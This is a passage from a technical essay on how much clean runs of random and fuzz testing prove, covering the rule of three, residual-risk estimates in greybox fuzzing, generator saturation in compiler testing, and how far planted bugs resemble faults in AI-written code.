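Before the repairs, CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs, which put its failure rate at roughly 8% to 22%. The repairs probably lowered that rate by a factor of more than 5,000.

Short runs show much less. A property-based test usually tries a hundred inputs, and if they all pass, that only shows that the failure rate is probably below 3%. A function that fails on 1% of inputs passes such a run more than a third of the time.

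The inputs also have to be new. If a model has repaired a program until it passes 1,000 particular inputs, running them again shows that the repairs worked on those inputs, but it doesn't put an upper limit on how often the program fails on others.

### Why the limit holds for only one generator

The rule limits how often the program fails on inputs from the generator used in the test. Suppose a function takes a 32-bit integer and fails on exactly one of the 4,294,967,296 possible values. The chance that 200,000 evenly distributed draws include that value is about

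200,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 1 in 21,000

A 95% chance of finding the failure would take about 13 billion random draws. The rule of three is still correct here, because the failure rate among random draws is far below its limit of 1.5 in 100,000. But if the value that triggers the failure is 0, which users may enter every day, that limit is not a useful estimate of how often they will see the failure.

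A generator that always tries boundary values, such as 0 and the two ends of the range, finds this fault at once if it lies on a boundary. If the function fails on 1,234,567,890 instead, those values don't help. Including boundary values makes a test better at finding faults, but they don't count towards n because they aren't drawn at random, so they don't lower the limit that the rule of three gives.

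However long a generator runs, it can't find a fault that is triggered only by inputs it never produces. For example, Alex Groce and Regehr point out that Csmith can never find a bug in GCC's optimization of string comparisons, because it can't generate code that compares strings. Similarly, the generator that made a million texts to test Syzygy's Rust translation of Zopfli never produced an empty input, on which the translation always fails. The tests put the failure rate below 3 in a million, but only for texts generated the same way.

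### When each input depends on earlier ones

The rule of three doesn't apply to a coverage-guided fuzzer, because its inputs are not independent. The fuzzer builds new inputs from ones it has already tried, so the chance of triggering a given bug changes during the run, and a first hour without failures puts no upper limit on the chance of a failure in the second. For example, suppose a decoder accepts only files beginning with "RLE1" and has a bug just after that check. The fuzzer has almost no chance of triggering the bug at first, but may do so within a few tries once it has a file that begins correctly.

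*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows methods from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. It applies them to residual risk, the probability that the next input triggers a bug nobody has found. If no input has triggered a bug so far, one that does must make the program do something new. The
probability of new behaviour is therefore an upper limit on the residual risk, and a fuzzer can estimate it from what it has already recorded.

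Alan Turing and I. J. Good's basic estimate of the chance that the next observation shows a new kind of behaviour is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests it on a simulation of wartime codebreaking. Among 2,000 messages, 802 keys occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message had a new key was 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of 1,000 further messages, 41.2% had a new key.

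A program needs a different count, because one input can run many pieces of code. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example with 190 runs, in which 1,533 pieces of code ran exactly once. The basic estimate is 1,533/190 ≈ 8.07, which can't be a probability. But all 1,533 pieces belonged to just three runs, two of which had entered a rarely used part of the program. Lee and Böhme therefore count runs instead of pieces of code:

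chance of new code ≈ runs that reached code no other run reached / all runs

In the example, this gives 3/190, or about 1.6%.

In the first test of the estimate, coverage guidance was switched off so that the inputs were independent. During one 24-hour run on the font library FreeType, 59 inputs reached code that no other input had. When the fuzzer then ran as many new inputs as in the whole first run, 58 of them reached new code, close to the 59 that the estimate predicted.

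However, the estimate is a loose upper limit on the risk of a bug, because most newly reached code contains no bug. On four programs with known bugs, it was on average about 40 to 350 times the measured risk. If the inputs are independent, the rule of three gives a tighter limit whenever more than three runs have each reached code that no other run reached. In the FreeType run, that limit would be about 20 times lower than the estimate. The estimate is more useful for deciding whether further fuzzing is likely to reach anything new.

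With coverage guidance switched on, simply counting over the whole run puts the risk too low, because most of the runs come from before the fuzzer found its latest inputs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied this bias. One of their remedies makes a separate estimate for each input in the fuzzer's pool and weights it by how often the fuzzer will pick that input. Suppose the pool holds two files that the fuzzer picks equally often:

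| File | Mutations run | Runs that reached code no other mutation of the file reached |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 10,000 | 5 |
| New | 20 | 4 |

With Lee and Böhme's way of counting, the chance that the next input reaches new code is

½ × 5/10,000 + ½ × 4/20 ≈ 0.10

Pooling the runs would give at most 9/10,020, or about 0.0009, because mutations of the old file far outnumber those of the new one.

On eight programs, the weighted estimate was typically about 30 times too high, compared with about 70 times for the original version, which counts pieces of code. Another method, which uses only the data since the pool last grew, was at least 100 times too low on every program. Overestimating the risk wastes computing time, which is a smaller problem than stopping too early because the estimate is 100 times too low.

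A tester who wants a simpler answer can stop adding files to the pool and let the fuzzer continue. If the fuzzer keeps picking and mutating files at random in the same way, the new inputs are independent and the rule of three applies to them. The resulting limit holds only for mutations of the files in that pool.

### Saturation

When developers keep fixing the bugs that one generator finds, it eventually stops finding new ones even though others remain. Groce and Regehr call this saturation. The generator can't produce inputs that trigger some of the remaining bugs, and the rest are too rare for it to trigger in a reasonable time. Suppose three bugs appear in one in ten, one in 10,000 and one in a billion generated test programs, respectively. An overnight run of 200,000 programs will almost certainly expose the first two. Once those are fixed, each further night has about a one in 5,000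 chance of exposing the third.

The two researchers saw this repeatedly while fuzzing a compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains. They found a few bugs immediately, then nothing new for days. Adding new kinds of mutation exposed more, but then more than a month of fuzzing and over a billion compilations turned up only a few bugs. They then added sample programs from the rest of the compiler's test collection and quickly found several more, some in a component they had not fuzzed before. The fuzzer had kept reaching new paths through the compiler during these slow periods, so rising coverage did not mean that it would soon find a bug.

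*Sysyphuzz* reports that coverage of the Linux kernel has essentially stopped growing after years of fuzzing by Google. The paper therefore looks for bugs in code that Google's fuzzer had reached but seldom run.

Even a very long clean run can be a sign of saturation. In July 2019, Regehr ran a million Csmith programs on LLVM overnight without a crash or a miscompilation, which puts the failure rate below 3 in a million. In *CSMITHEDGE*, Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson suspected that the protective checks around arithmetic made Csmith's programs too uniform. They removed these checks wherever a program ran safely without them, and relaxed some of Csmith's other restrictions. The changed generator exposed seven new miscompilation bugs in recent versions of GCC, LLVM and Microsoft's compiler that intensive testing with ordinary Csmith had missed.

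Regehr deliberately brought CCC to saturation with YARPGen by repairing the compiler until an overnight run found no bugs. Csmith's overnight run also found none, which is better evidence of correctness, but Regehr has no doubt that CCC contains more bugs that neither generator can reach.

### What to report with a clean run

"No failures in 100,000 tests" leaves out most of what a reader needs. For the run-length encoder, a useful report might look like this:

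| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Input distribution | Random strings of 0 to 20 characters, drawn evenly from a to z and 0 to 9 |
| Tests that reached the comparison | 98,000 of 100,000; the other 2,000 timed out |
| What the harness compared | The decoded text with the original text |
| Planted bugs caught | 45 of 50 |

The first row shows that the run provides no evidence about spaces or capital letters. The second gives the n for the rule of three, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/98,000, or about 3 in 100,000. This limit applies only to inputs that finish in time. The other 2,000 need to be checked separately because the program may be failing on them. The third row shows that an encoder that compresses nothing would pass.

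The number of tests that reach the comparison can be much smaller than the number that run. Even-Mendoza and colleagues had to discard programs that had undefined behaviour or ran for more than 50 seconds. In VERT's bounded checks of Rust translations, none of the 90 recorded passes reached the comparison, so n was zero and the passes gave no limit.

The share of planted bugs caught measures the generator and the oracle together. A planted bug counts as caught only if the generator produces an input that triggers it and the oracle notices the result, whereas coverage shows only that some input reached the code. Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023) describe mutation analysis as the gold standard for judging tests and argue for using it on fuzzers too. In the re-test of Rust translations, the share caught ranged from 20% to 91%, so clean results deserved very different levels of trust.

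### Do planted bugs resemble the faults that AI models make?

Most tools plant bugs by making a small change to correct code, such as replacing < with <=. Even for code written by people, it is uncertain whether catching these bugs predicts catching real ones. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) compared planted bugs with real ones. Bugs planted by a language model had a real-bug detection rate of 91.1%, compared with 40.1% to 66.9% for older tools. But on a separate measure, only 52% of the planted bugs from even the best method were coupled with a real bug, which roughly means that the same tests expose both.

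For AI-written code, the best direct comparison comes from Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*. They asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to add features to Python projects without breaking anything, and collected the cases in which an existing test then failed. They compared these accidental bugs with two kinds of deliberate ones:

| Origin of the bug | Files changed | Net lines added | Fixed by Claude Sonnet 4 |
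|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith, which uses rules and rewriting by a model | 1.2 | −3 | 65.9% |
| An agent told to plant a subtle bug | 1.3 | 12 | 54.6% |
| An agent adding a feature | 4.2 | 416 | 41.4% |

SWE-smith's bugs were mostly errors in logic and conditions, while the agent told to plant bugs tended to introduce faulty bookkeeping and unintended changes to data. The accidental bugs were spread more evenly across types, much like bugs from real projects.

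This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The accidental changes include the whole new feature, so their size doesn't show how large the fault was. If the tests still passed, the researchers had the agent continue until one failed, so some of the bugs are not entirely natural. Every bug in the collection also broke an existing test, but the faults that matter most after a clean run are those that break no existing test.

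Studies disagree about how much AI bugs differ from human ones. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one study that found many of the same mistakes in AI and human code, and another, by Tambon and colleagues, that found ten patterns unlike human bugs. According to *What is the Difference Between Me and You* (2026), Tambon's categories include misread tasks, missing corner cases and references to objects that don't exist. A tool can imitate a missing corner case by deleting a condition, but it can hardly imitate a misread task with one small change, because misreading the task may make the whole program consistently compute the wrong thing.

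There is also evidence that old human bugs are a fair substitute for AI-written ones in some settings. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) had seven models, all now outdated, complete code at places where programmers had once made mistakes. Of the bugs the models produced, 44% were identical to the historical ones. The study deliberately used bug-prone code, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary code.

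Newer methods try to plant more realistic faults. *SWE-Synth* (2025) removes the body of a function and has a model write it again, which can produce faults that need repairs in several places. In one case, the model left out the handling of invalid data. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) asks a model for a faulty program that passes a task's basic tests but fails a larger hidden set. Those faults are closer to the ones a clean run might have missed, though the model still makes them on purpose. *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of bugs planted by GPT-5 and a smaller model, concedes that naturally occurring AI faults would be more realistic but describes them as infeasible to collect at scale.

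A small set of known faults already exists for testing generators. Regehr published each of the 11 repairs to CCC separately, so a tester could undo them one at a time and see whether another generator finds the fault. However, YARPGen found all 11 faults, so they can't show how well a generator detects the kinds of fault that YARPGen misses.
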